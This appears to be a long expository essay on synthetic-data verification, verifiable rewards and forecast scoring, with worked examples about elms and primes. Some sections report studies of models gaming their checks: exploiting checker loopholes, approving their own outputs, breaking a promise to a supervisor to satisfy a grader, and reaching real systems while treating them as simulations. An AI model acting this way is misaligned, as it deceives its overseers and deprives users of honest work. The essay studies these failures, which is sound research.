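With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the accepted answers becomes perfectly accurate if the model's error rate is below this threshold, and always wrong if it is above. A botanist who accepts 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones has a threshold of 0.86, so their filtering could make up for the errors of a model that is wrong five times out of six. A judge who accepts 90% of claims, whether true or false, has a threshold of 0.5, the same as having no verifier.

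The change was more gradual in the eigenvalue task. Retraining on 10 million unchecked answers produced a worse network than the one that generated them, while filtering with a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy. When the check let through roughly half of the wrong answers, the retrained network was about as accurate as the original.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, the language model Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and Llama-3 selected the ones it found most probable. Llama-3 writes better summaries, but its selection was about as useful as a random one, and Llama-2 did better at selecting from its own summaries. Selecting summaries by comparing them with human-written ones worked best. Training on the best eighth of the generated summaries gave better results than training on all the human-written ones.

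### A verifier with a bias

The threshold formula treats all wrong answers as equally likely to get through. But a botanist who believes that every elm is tall will let the same mistake through every time. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied verifiers with this kind of consistent bias, using linear regression. Suppose young elms grow by θ metres a year, so that a tree's growth in x years is

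y = θx + noise

A model estimates θ from some real measurements and then generates further pairs of x and y. The verifier accepts a pair if

|y − θ_c x| ≤ r|x| + σ_c

Here θ_c is the verifier's centre, the growth rate it treats as most plausible. The radius r determines how strict it is, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and the true θ, which Yi and colleagues assume is at most r. The verifier only answers yes or no, and doesn't have to state θ_c. For example, a forester may reject a figure as far too low without having a better one in mind.

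Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three parts:

synthetic variance + verification variance + (verification bias)²

Synthetic variance comes from chance in generating the batch, and it shrinks as more generated pairs pass the verifier. Verification variance is the random error left over from the original estimate. Verification bias is the systematic pull towards the verifier's centre, and a larger batch does not remove it.

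If the verifier has no bias, n₀ real measurements and n₁ accepted pairs give an error of about m/n₁ + m²/n₀, in units of the noise variance, where m is below 1 and is smaller for a stricter verifier. Without retraining, the error would be 1/n₀. With m = 0.8, 100 real measurements and 1,000 accepted pairs, retraining reduces the error from 0.01 to about 0.0072. This improvement comes entirely from the verifier's information, since no more trees were measured. If the verifier is biased, retraining helps only when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

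### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi and colleagues proved that over many rounds the estimate converges to the verifier's centre, θ_c, rather than to the true value. Apart from sampling noise, each round shrinks the estimate's distance from θ_c by at least a fixed factor. The noise disappears only if the number of accepted pairs keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

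Suppose the true growth rate is 1.0 metre a year, the verifier's centre is 1.2, and the model starts at 0.5. If there is no noise and the gap to the centre shrinks by a fifth each round, the estimate after k rounds is

θₖ = 1.2 − 0.7 × 0.8ᵏ

After five rounds it is about 0.97, and after six about 1.02, so the model is almost exactly right. It then rises to 1.12 after ten rounds and approaches 1.2. A developer who stopped after six rounds would think the method works very well, and the verifier's answers would not show that further rounds make the model worse.

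The final error of 0.2 is smaller than the initial error of 0.5. But if the model had started at 0.9, the same verifier would have doubled its error in the long run. A filter that improves a poor model can therefore make a good one worse. The filter doesn't have to be very strict. If the noise follows a bell curve, a verifier can shrink the gap between the model and the verifier's centre by a fifth per round, even if it rejects only about 4% of the output once the model has reached that centre.

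A verifier that rejects errors in only one direction is worse. For the simpler task of estimating an average, Yi and colleagues proved that the estimate drifts downwards without bound if the verifier rejects only values above some limit. A fact-checker who removes exaggerations but not understatements might have a similar effect.

The theorem also assumes that after the first round, the model learns only from accepted output, with no real measurements. If a tenth of the data in every round of the example came from new, unbiased measurements, the estimate would settle at about 1.13. A small share of human text therefore reduces the effect of the verifier's bias but does not remove it.

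### Digits, summaries and partial evidence

Yi and colleagues simulated regressions over 60 rounds with a biased verifier while the number of samples grew from 100 to 5,500. The estimates converged to the verifier's centre, as the theorem predicts, and converged faster when the verifier was stricter.

The second experiment began with an image generator trained on only 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. The verifier was a program trained to distinguish real digits from generated ones, and each round kept the 10% of images of each digit that it scored as most realistic. After 40 rounds, the generator had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 21.17. This measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 real images reached 17.56. Retraining without the filter made the images much worse.

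The improvement depended on more than the generator's 500 images, because the strongest verifier had learned from all 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer images gave smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse. A second measure, which estimates how probable real digits are under the model, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. Meanwhile, the images kept looking sharper because the verifier selected for realism. This is the closest the experiments with real data come to the reversal in the growth-rate example.

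For the third experiment, Yi and colleagues trained a small language model on an eighth of a set of news articles with summaries. In each of 15 rounds, they kept the eighth of its new summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Quality rose and then levelled off, whereas it fluctuated around its starting point without filtering. Since the verifier had the human-written summaries, the experiment is good evidence that filtering can help, but it doesn't test how a biased verifier affects language.

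Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, found that the effect of strictness is more complicated than Yi and colleagues' simplified design suggests. When developers retrain only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computation, making the check stricter can first reduce the error and then increase it, even if the verifier is centred exactly on the truth. This is partly because too few samples pass. If the model's output hardly varies, a strict check also mostly passes cases that the model already had right, so retraining teaches it little.

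### How little outside help is enough

Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, asked how good the outside information has to be. In their procedure, the model tries each question several times and keeps its correct answers. Questions it fails go to an outside source, such as a group of people, and all of that source's answers enter the training data, right or wrong. They proved that the model eventually answers nearly every question correctly if the source is right on some fixed fraction of the questions it receives. If the source is right on only one in ten, they guarantee 99% accuracy after 74 rounds.

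The result is weaker than it seems because the procedure also needs a perfect check on the model's own answers. Such a check is realistic for arithmetic, and Amin and colleagues tested the procedure on school mathematics problems with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The model initially solved 21.9% of the test problems. Five rounds of training on its own unfiltered answers lowered the score to 15.3%, while filtering against the known answers raised it to 37.1%. Adding answers to the problems the model had failed raised the score to 44.6%, although many of those answers were wrong. They came from an untrained copy of the same model, so the answer key was the only real outside signal. On programming problems, the additional answers made little difference to the test results.

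No such key exists for most claims about elms, and verifiers who know only part of the subject can do harm. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied institutions such as hospitals, which can check generated data only against their own records. In their model, selecting the data closest to this local reference drives variety towards zero, even if developers keep all the earlier data. A forester who has seen only English elms could similarly keep rejecting accurate descriptions of wych elms. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by combining references from several institutions without pooling their raw data.

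### From parameters to reference

Yi and colleagues' theorem is about a model's parameters, not what its words mean. In the example, the model ends with a false growth rate for elms, but the figure is still about elms. In a related point about accuracy, *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that filtering moves collapse to the verifier's preferred output instead of eliminating it.

A word may lose its reference if the verifier's errors about it come from something else in the world. Suppose a forester has confused elms with oaks, and so accepts descriptions of "elms" that mention acorns and rejects those that mention winged seeds. Repeated filtering would pull the models towards the forester's descriptions, even if earlier models had learned accurate ones from botanists. On Evans's account, though not on the chain view, their word "elm" could then come to refer to oaks. On either view, the filter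 can't connect the models to elms any better than the forester is connected to them.

Under the selection condition, filtering is more promising than just adding text, because the verifier's verdicts determine which output the model learns from. But if the verifier is consistently mistaken, training may select states because they track the mistake rather than the trees.

### Who checks the verifier

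Someone has to check how good the verifier is, which seems to require another verifier. *D3-Gym* (2026), a collection of data-analysis tasks, used GPT-5.2 to judge outputs and compared its judgments with one author's on 52 of them. The two agreed on 48. GPT-5.2 rejected the other four, which the author had accepted. The paper treated the author's judgments as correct.

The checks therefore ultimately relied on one person's judgment of a small sample. The published figures imply that the author rejected 22 outputs and that the model also rejected all of them. A judge that accepted a tenth of all bad outputs would still have about a one-in-ten chance of rejecting all 22.

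Adding more models may not help. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) points out that when the same model writes and checks the text, the verifier inherits the writer's biases. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) warns that a verifier retrained along with the model can reinforce its own errors. In Yi and colleagues' terms, the centre would then move, and nothing would hold it near the truth.

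In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a general argument that checking a system requires an "anchor", their broad term for any point where outside information or a standard authorised by people enters the system. Suppose two situations leave the same record inside the system, but its behaviour is right in one and wrong in the other. A checker that reads only the record must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding more checkers that read the same record would not fix this.

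One of their examples is closely related to reference. A programming agent has to update service A, which it can reach only through the label "target". If the label leads to service B instead, and everything the agent can read stays the same, its word "target" refers to a different service, and the agent cannot tell. A more familiar case is a bibliography entry, which can look complete even if the cited paper doesn't exist. Only a search of the literature can show whether it does.

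The argument rules out a checker that is right in every possible case, but a model that reads only the record can still catch many mistakes, such as two incompatible dates for the same event. Where the record leaves the matter open, the proof shows that outside information is needed, though it need not come from a person. Li and colleagues accept this and allow data, sensors and automated checks to supply it. They hold that human judgment is indispensable for setting and revising the goals and standards that a system serves. This nearly follows by definition, because they consider only systems that serve people and define the goal as whatever an authorised person or institution stipulates.

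A genetic test can help determine whether a particular sapling is an elm, so that chain of checks can end at the tree. But the people who use the word "elm" have to decide whether botanists should extend it to a newly discovered species, because that question is about the standard itself. Their judgment can still be poor. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

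### What a verifier can anchor

A verifier's quality depends on where its judgments come from. A botanist examining a leaf is a good source, while another model trained on the same web pages is a poor one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks signals on this basis, with running code and checking proofs at the top, trained judges lower, and a model's own signals at the bottom. A program can check whether a number is prime by testing for divisors, without any judge. To check claims about the 2026 storm, a verifier needs records from the people and instruments that tracked it.

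Consistent errors in sensitivity again do more harm than random ones, because each round of filtering repeats them. A verifier trained before 2026 might reject every accurate report of the storm, because the only storm by that name in its training data took a different path.

Selection is the main advantage of filtered text over ordinary text. But *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) warns that a verifier that checks only final answers also passes lucky guesses, and that retraining then teaches the faulty reasoning behind them. For example, a text may correctly call a tree an elm because of its height, when its lopsided leaves are better evidence.

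Coverage depends on both the writer and the verifier. The filter keeps accurate descriptions of wych elms only if the model writes them and the verifier recognises the trees. The storm's name can enter the loop only after someone supplies a report of the storm, because the verifier's yes or no doesn't include the storm's path.

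## Rewarding answers that can be checked by rule or by running code

A filter only determines which texts a model learns to imitate. Developers can also turn the result of checking an answer into a score and train the model to give answers that score well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does this with a fixed check and is now a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming. It seems well suited to meeting the selection condition, because each score strengthens or weakens the internal states that produced the answer. But training strengthens any states that produce passing answers, so we need to know what the check depends on and how else a model could pass it.

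### One update, step by step

Suppose the model is asked for the smallest prime number above 113 and samples four answers: 127, 119, 121 and 117. A program compares each one with the stored answer, 127, and gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean reward, 0.25, from each reward gives an advantage of 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. Training then raises the probability of the first answer's tokens in proportion to 0.75 and lowers the probability of each other answer's tokens in proportion to 0.25.

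The usual version of this method, group-relative policy optimization, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, write the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. Clipping limits how far a round of updates can move a token's probability.

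If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When a model is right with probability μ, a group of N answers is mixed with probability

1 − μᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

If a model gives four answers to a question, the chance that at least one is correct is 68% when the model is right a quarter of the time, but only 0.04% when it is right once in 10,000 attempts. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make a model more reliable at what it sometimes gets right, but it is a very slow way to teach a fact the model would hardly ever guess.

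Rewarding checked answers can also reduce variety, even when the check makes no mistakes. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and one in 20 of all its answers is right by an unusual route. A group of eight answers then has a 66% chance of producing an update without including the unusual route, by Plyusov and colleagues' formula. The chance is 45% for groups of two, which often produce no update, and 19% for groups of 32. Updates that miss the unusual route can make it less likely and the common routes more likely. In Plyusov and colleagues' experiments, groups of eight gave better first answers than groups of two, but a lower chance that at least one of 256 answers was right. Giving less weight to groups with many correct answers partly solved the problem, and raised one model's average mathematics score over 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

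### Stored answers, tests and tools

The simplest check compares the model's answer with a stored one. It mostly errs by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. In an example from Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the stored answer is "No". A typical rule rejects "Quantum physics is not deterministic." Models adapt to these errors. In one of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, a model began answering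 in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

When a program checks the answer "lopsided" to a question about elm leaves, it compares the word with a stored answer and doesn't examine any elms. The reward therefore depends on elms only as far as the author of the answer key relied on them. If a botanist wrote the key after examining leaves, the connection to the tree is fairly direct. If a language model wrote it, the check can still be part of circular deference, even if it is strict and fully automatic.

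Running code is different because the program can be both what the model's words describe and what determines the reward. If a model claims that its function returns "true" for 127, a computer can run the function and check, without relying on anyone's opinion. But tests try only some inputs, while a claim that a function "finds prime numbers" covers all of them. A function that labels odd numbers prime and even numbers not prime passes tests on 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10 but fails on 9. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave a standard programming benchmark 80 times as many tests, models' scores fell by up to 29%. In another study, a program that searched for loopholes found an incorrect repair that passed the tests in 28.5% of the sampled software tasks.

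A model can also run code, use a calculator or search a database while answering. The tool's output becomes part of the model's input, but the model's parameters don't change unless it is later trained on the results. If the final answer earns a reward in that training, the update strengthens whatever led the model to call the tool and use its output. Developers could instead train the model to predict the tool's output as text, which would teach it to imitate the tool.

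Whether code was actually run matters because imitated output can look the same as real output. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to a set of test problems, although it had no way to run the code. Of the answers with code, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. But the model itself wrote any program output in these answers, so a mistake in its working can carry over into that output, whereas a real run would have exposed it.

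### What a proof checker settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects them.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean that build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026),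 the checks correspond to a list of four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, had published eight days before. Does the formal statement mean the same as the hypothesis in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile? Is that statement what the code actually proves? And does the proof depend on a bug in Lean?

People answered the last three questions by running programs. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs found that the theorem it proves is identical to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that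 the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran this check with Claude Code, a programming agent. This hardly weakens the result as evidence from outside a language model, because the verdicts came from the proof-checking programs and anyone can repeat the runs.

No machine could answer the first question. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, before there was a proof it could have been tailored to, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. People decide what "prime number" means in a formal proof, and the checker then verifies what follows from that definition. If Mathlib had counted 1 as a prime, as Lehmer's list did, the kernel would still have accepted valid proofs about the numbers defined that way.

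The formal statement can also differ from the intended one in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from this post that counts 290 theorems with code and identifies around 38 cases where the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code only covers a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it had. But if developers let a model write the formal statement and rewarded it whenever Lean accepted its code, the model could earn the reward by proving something easier. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that found thousands of defects, including trivially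 true statements.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". It is a form of deference, since few people will read 17 million lines, but it relies on a computation that others can repeat. A gardener who asks about a doubtful tree may be relying on another model's text. The Riemann proof is therefore the best example of how much an automatic check can settle about an abstract subject. How training on such checks changes a model internally is a separate question.

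### Random mistakes and mistakes a model can find

Suppose a check wrongly accepts a fraction ρ₊ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ₋ of right ones. A wrong answer then earns ρ₊ on average, and a right one earns 1 − ρ₋. Subtracting the group's mean leaves only the difference between them:

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

This is the same quantity as d, the measure of a signal's sensitivity. A model should therefore learn about four fifths as fast from a botanist with a d of 0.8 as from perfect verdicts, if the botanist's mistakes are random. According to theory and some experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review, learning slows as J falls, stops at zero, and reverses below zero. One model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a model from another family collapsed when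 30% were reversed, so the formula isn't a guarantee.

Consistent mistakes are far more damaging if the model can trigger them. In another experiment from the review, researchers altered an accurate check so that it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it was trained with the unaltered check. If the model rarely wrote "python" at first, J would have been close to 1 on its early answers. As training made the word more common, the check stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In another study, a language model acting as judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

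Developers should therefore measure a check's sensitivity on the model's answers late in training as well as at the start. Gupta and Joshi recommend this and note that few studies do so.

### Scores that rise without information

A reward can raise a model's score even when it carries no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards and tested it on 500 other problems from a standard test set. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding particular wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the requested format by 13.8. Rewarding answers by coin toss, which has a J of zero, raised it by 21.4 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse.

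On average, rewards decided by coin toss should raise the probability of each answer as much as they lower it. In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which caps how much a token's probability can change at each step of training. Suppose the cap is a fifth in either direction. A token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the cap, but it can fall only to 72%. Random rewards therefore tend to favour whatever was already probable. In this model, that included reasoning in Python, which rose from 65% of answers to more than 90%.

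*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had seen the test problems before, and finds that only correct rewards consistently help on new ones. By Gupta and Joshi's figures, the model could complete 54.6% of the test problems from the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds that worthless rewards can switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems with no reported contamination, and holds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probabilities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, which suggests that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour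 that the prompt already elicits.

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open. Under all these explanations, the gains came from what the model had learned earlier, so they are not evidence that training strengthened states for tracking the right answers. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. A developer who wants to know whether a reward works as an anchor should test the model on new questions, repeat the experiment with another model family, and compare the result with a run on random rewards.

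### Siding with the grader

Even with an informative reward, a model may learn to track the grader's verdict rather than what the reward is meant to measure. It is hard to tell which it has learned when the two agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained the two copies on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards.

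In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to favor the grader over users and developers more than earlier ones did, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, a note in the input showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to satisfy the grader.

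These results don't show that "odd" or "promise" had lost its reference. A model that knowingly gives an even number to someone who asked for an odd one still has to tell odd from even, and the late version's reasoning often mentioned the conflict about the promise. But the selection condition requires a reward to strengthen states because they carry correct information about the thing. The experiment is good evidence that a model can also learn to follow the grader, and that more training strengthens this tendency. Such a model would describe elms correctly if it predicted that the grader knew about elms, but might not otherwise.

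There is less evidence about factual accuracy after such training. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, training with uncorrected errors in the rewards lowered a small Llama model's score on school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, although the training did not reward answers about science. In another, a weak language model judged medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria this judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. These studies show that poor checks can make a model less accurate, but not that accurate checks on arithmetic or code make it more accurate about trees, and the selection condition gives no reason to expect that.

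### When the model scores itself

Stored answers are expensive, so developers have looked for rewards that the model can compute itself. Xiao and colleagues keep the stored answer but replace the rule that compares it with the model's answer. Their reward is the probability the model assigns to the stored answer, given the answer it produced. For a question whose stored answer was 14, the answer 14 scored 0.752, 13 scored 0.313 and 94 scored almost nothing. The stored answer still comes from outside the model, but the model's own probabilities now determine the score.

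Majority voting rewards answers without an answer key. The model answers a question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Suppose the model calls 119, which is 7 times 17, prime in six answers out of ten. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.6 gives each of the six wrong answers an advantage of 0.4 and each of the four correct ones an advantage of −0.6. Training then makes the mistake more common.

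Rewarding answers that match the majority vote can work surprisingly well at first. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority answer and so correctly earned no reward. Such rewards can improve models on small sets of problems, but in longer runs on large sets they eventually failed. In one of these runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

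A model can also judge its own answers. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) split instructions into checklists, such as three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", and rewarded the share of items that an answer satisfied. With a separate language model as judge, the trained model's instruction-following improved by up to 11.1 percentage points. When the model judged itself, its rewards rose but its accuracy under an independent check fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. It could raise its reward by writing better answers or by approving everything, and training favoured approving everything. Adding examples with known verdicts, which are an outside signal, reduced the problem.

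*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studied a similar loop without rewards. In each of five rounds, four small code models wrote programs, a check selected 5,000 of them, and the models trained on the selection. The outside checks tested whether the code compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. In self-review, the model scored its own programs and kept the highest-scoring quarter. The table shows accuracy on one set of programming problems for the best check of each kind.

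| Model | Start | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended well below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, but self-review did best for three of the four models in the table. On a second set of problems, the same self-reviews did worse than no review for three of the four. The outside checks were also very weak, because code that wrongly calls 119 prime still compiles. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what proper tests would have done.

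The theoretical part of their argument is stronger. If a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, selecting by that score has no effect. In the clearest case, the models' scores for their own code rose while the code got worse. A self-scored reward adds no information about the world beyond what the model has already learned, so it can't correct an error the model makes consistently. A little outside information can make a large difference. Gupta and Joshi report that adding a Lean check to majority voting gave an average score of 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on the true answers.

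### Simulated machines and real ones

Much of the training for agents takes place on isolated computers with invented files, customers and companies, where a program can check whether the model completed its task. This practice can tie some of a model's words to real things, but not others. A file on a practice machine is a real file, even if its contents are invented, and a program that crashes there really crashes. But an invented customer doesn't exist, so handling that customer's record can't strengthen a state in the model for carrying correct information about a person. Under the selection condition, the practice therefore does nothing to tie "customer" to real customers. On the chain view, the word still refers to customers, because the model learned it from people's text.

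A model that practises only in simulations also gets no reward for telling them apart from reality. If no server in training belongs to anyone, a state that tracks whether a server has an owner can't affect the reward. In September 2026, Anthropic published an account of cybersecurity tests in which its models reached real systems after being told that they were in a simulation, and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Unlike the agent whose label "target" leads to the wrong service without any sign, these models had evidence that could have corrected them. The instructions may explain much of their behaviour, so the account doesn't establish that practice in simulations caused it. But it does show that a model can handle servers skilfully and still be wrong about whether they are real or simulated.

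Højmark and colleagues add that a model that tries to please graders can be wrong about whether it is being graded, and might then treat real work as another exercise. Developers could include training cases where signs that a task is real change which action earns the reward. However, Gupta and Joshi found no studies yet of how errors in the checks affect the training of agents.

### Which words a fixed check can reach

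The reward signal for "prime number" has the best possible origin, because a program can calculate the answer without consulting anyone's text. The signal for "elm" comes from an answer key, which a model may have written. The two signals also differ in sensitivity. A division test gives different results for 119, which isn't prime, and 127, which is, but a stored answer about elm leaves stays the same whatever the trees are like, until someone looks at one and corrects the key.

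The best reason to use these rewards is that training on them can select for states in the model that track what the task is about. This reason is strongest where passing the check by a shortcut is harder than doing the task. A model that has to classify new numbers by divisibility every time can hardly memorise them all, so training should favour states that track divisibility. A fixed list of questions about elms is easier to memorise, and if a judge grades the answers, the judge's habits may be easier to learn than botany.

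These checks cover little outside mathematics, code and other subjects with definite answers. Even a perfect answer key would hardly help a model learn about the storm that formed in 2026. A model whose training text ended earlier would almost never guess where the storm went, so nearly every group of answers would earn only zeros and produce no update. Developers could put a report of the storm in the input and reward correct answers about it. The model would then get better at reading reports, but it would still need to be given one.

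## Rewarding forecasts and actions by what happened

Developers can ask a model for a forecast, or let it act, and then base the reward on the result. A fixed check needs an answer that someone already knows, but a forecast can be about something nobody knows yet, such as where a storm still at sea will land, and be scored within days. No text contains the answer when the model makes its forecast, so the model can't earn the reward by repeating what people or other models have written.

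### Consequences instead of prejudgement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make the general case for grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment that measure what a model's action led to. They object to human prejudgement, in which an expert judges a model's proposed action before anyone has tried it, because a model trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. For example, an expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward. A person's opinion can therefore be a grounded reward if it is about the result.

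Silver and Sutton add that a model trained on experts' answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in theistic terms. People got past such ideas by running experiments. An agent that never tests its beliefs will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

Here "grounded" describes where a reward comes from, not what a word refers to, so this is a sixth sense besides the five that Coelho Mollo and Millière separate. Grounded rewards are still promising for the selection condition, because training then strengthens states according to what happened in the world, but this depends on the signal. Silver and Sutton's examples include carbon dioxide levels and exam results, as well as likes, sales and measurements from a materials simulator. A model rewarded with likes learns what people approve of, much as it would from a judge, and a simulator can only reflect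 what its programmers knew about the material.

Rewarding actions takes more work than rewarding forecasts because each trial shows only what one action led to. If a model proposes four treatments for a diseased elm, someone has to try each of them on a tree. Forecasting a storm's path doesn't change it, so we can score any number of forecasts against one outcome.

### Why honest probabilities score best

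To train a model on forecasts, developers pick a date and give the model only information published by then. They ask, for example, whether a storm will reach Florida by Friday, and the model answers with a probability p. Once the outcome is known, they set y to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and compute a reward. One common choice is the log score:

reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

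A forecast of 0.8 scores ln 0.8 (about −0.22) if the event happens and ln 0.2 (about −1.61) if it doesn't. Pre-training applies the same measure to predictions of the next token.

Suppose the evidence really supports a probability of 80%. A forecast of 0.8 then earns −0.50 on average, while 0.9 earns −0.54 and 0.6 earns −0.59. In general, if the evidence supports a probability q, the slope of the expected reward is

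q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p)

This is zero only when p = q, so the model does best by reporting the probability that its evidence supports. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. The Brier score, (p − y)², is also strictly proper, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, the expected penalty for an event with an 80% chance of happening would be 0.8 − 0.6p. This is lowest at p = 1, so training would push the model to forecast 100% instead of 80%.

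The training method can also stop a proper score from favouring honest forecasts. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaBet* that the usual group-relative update can change which probability training favours, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. If the honest forecast is 0.8, the model's forecasts cluster around it, and the reward is the negative Brier score, then the rewards vary four times as much when the event doesn't happen. The division therefore weakens the updates from those cases. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training would push the forecasts towards about 0.94. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of overconfidence in practice in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of one model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it.

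### What a better score consists of

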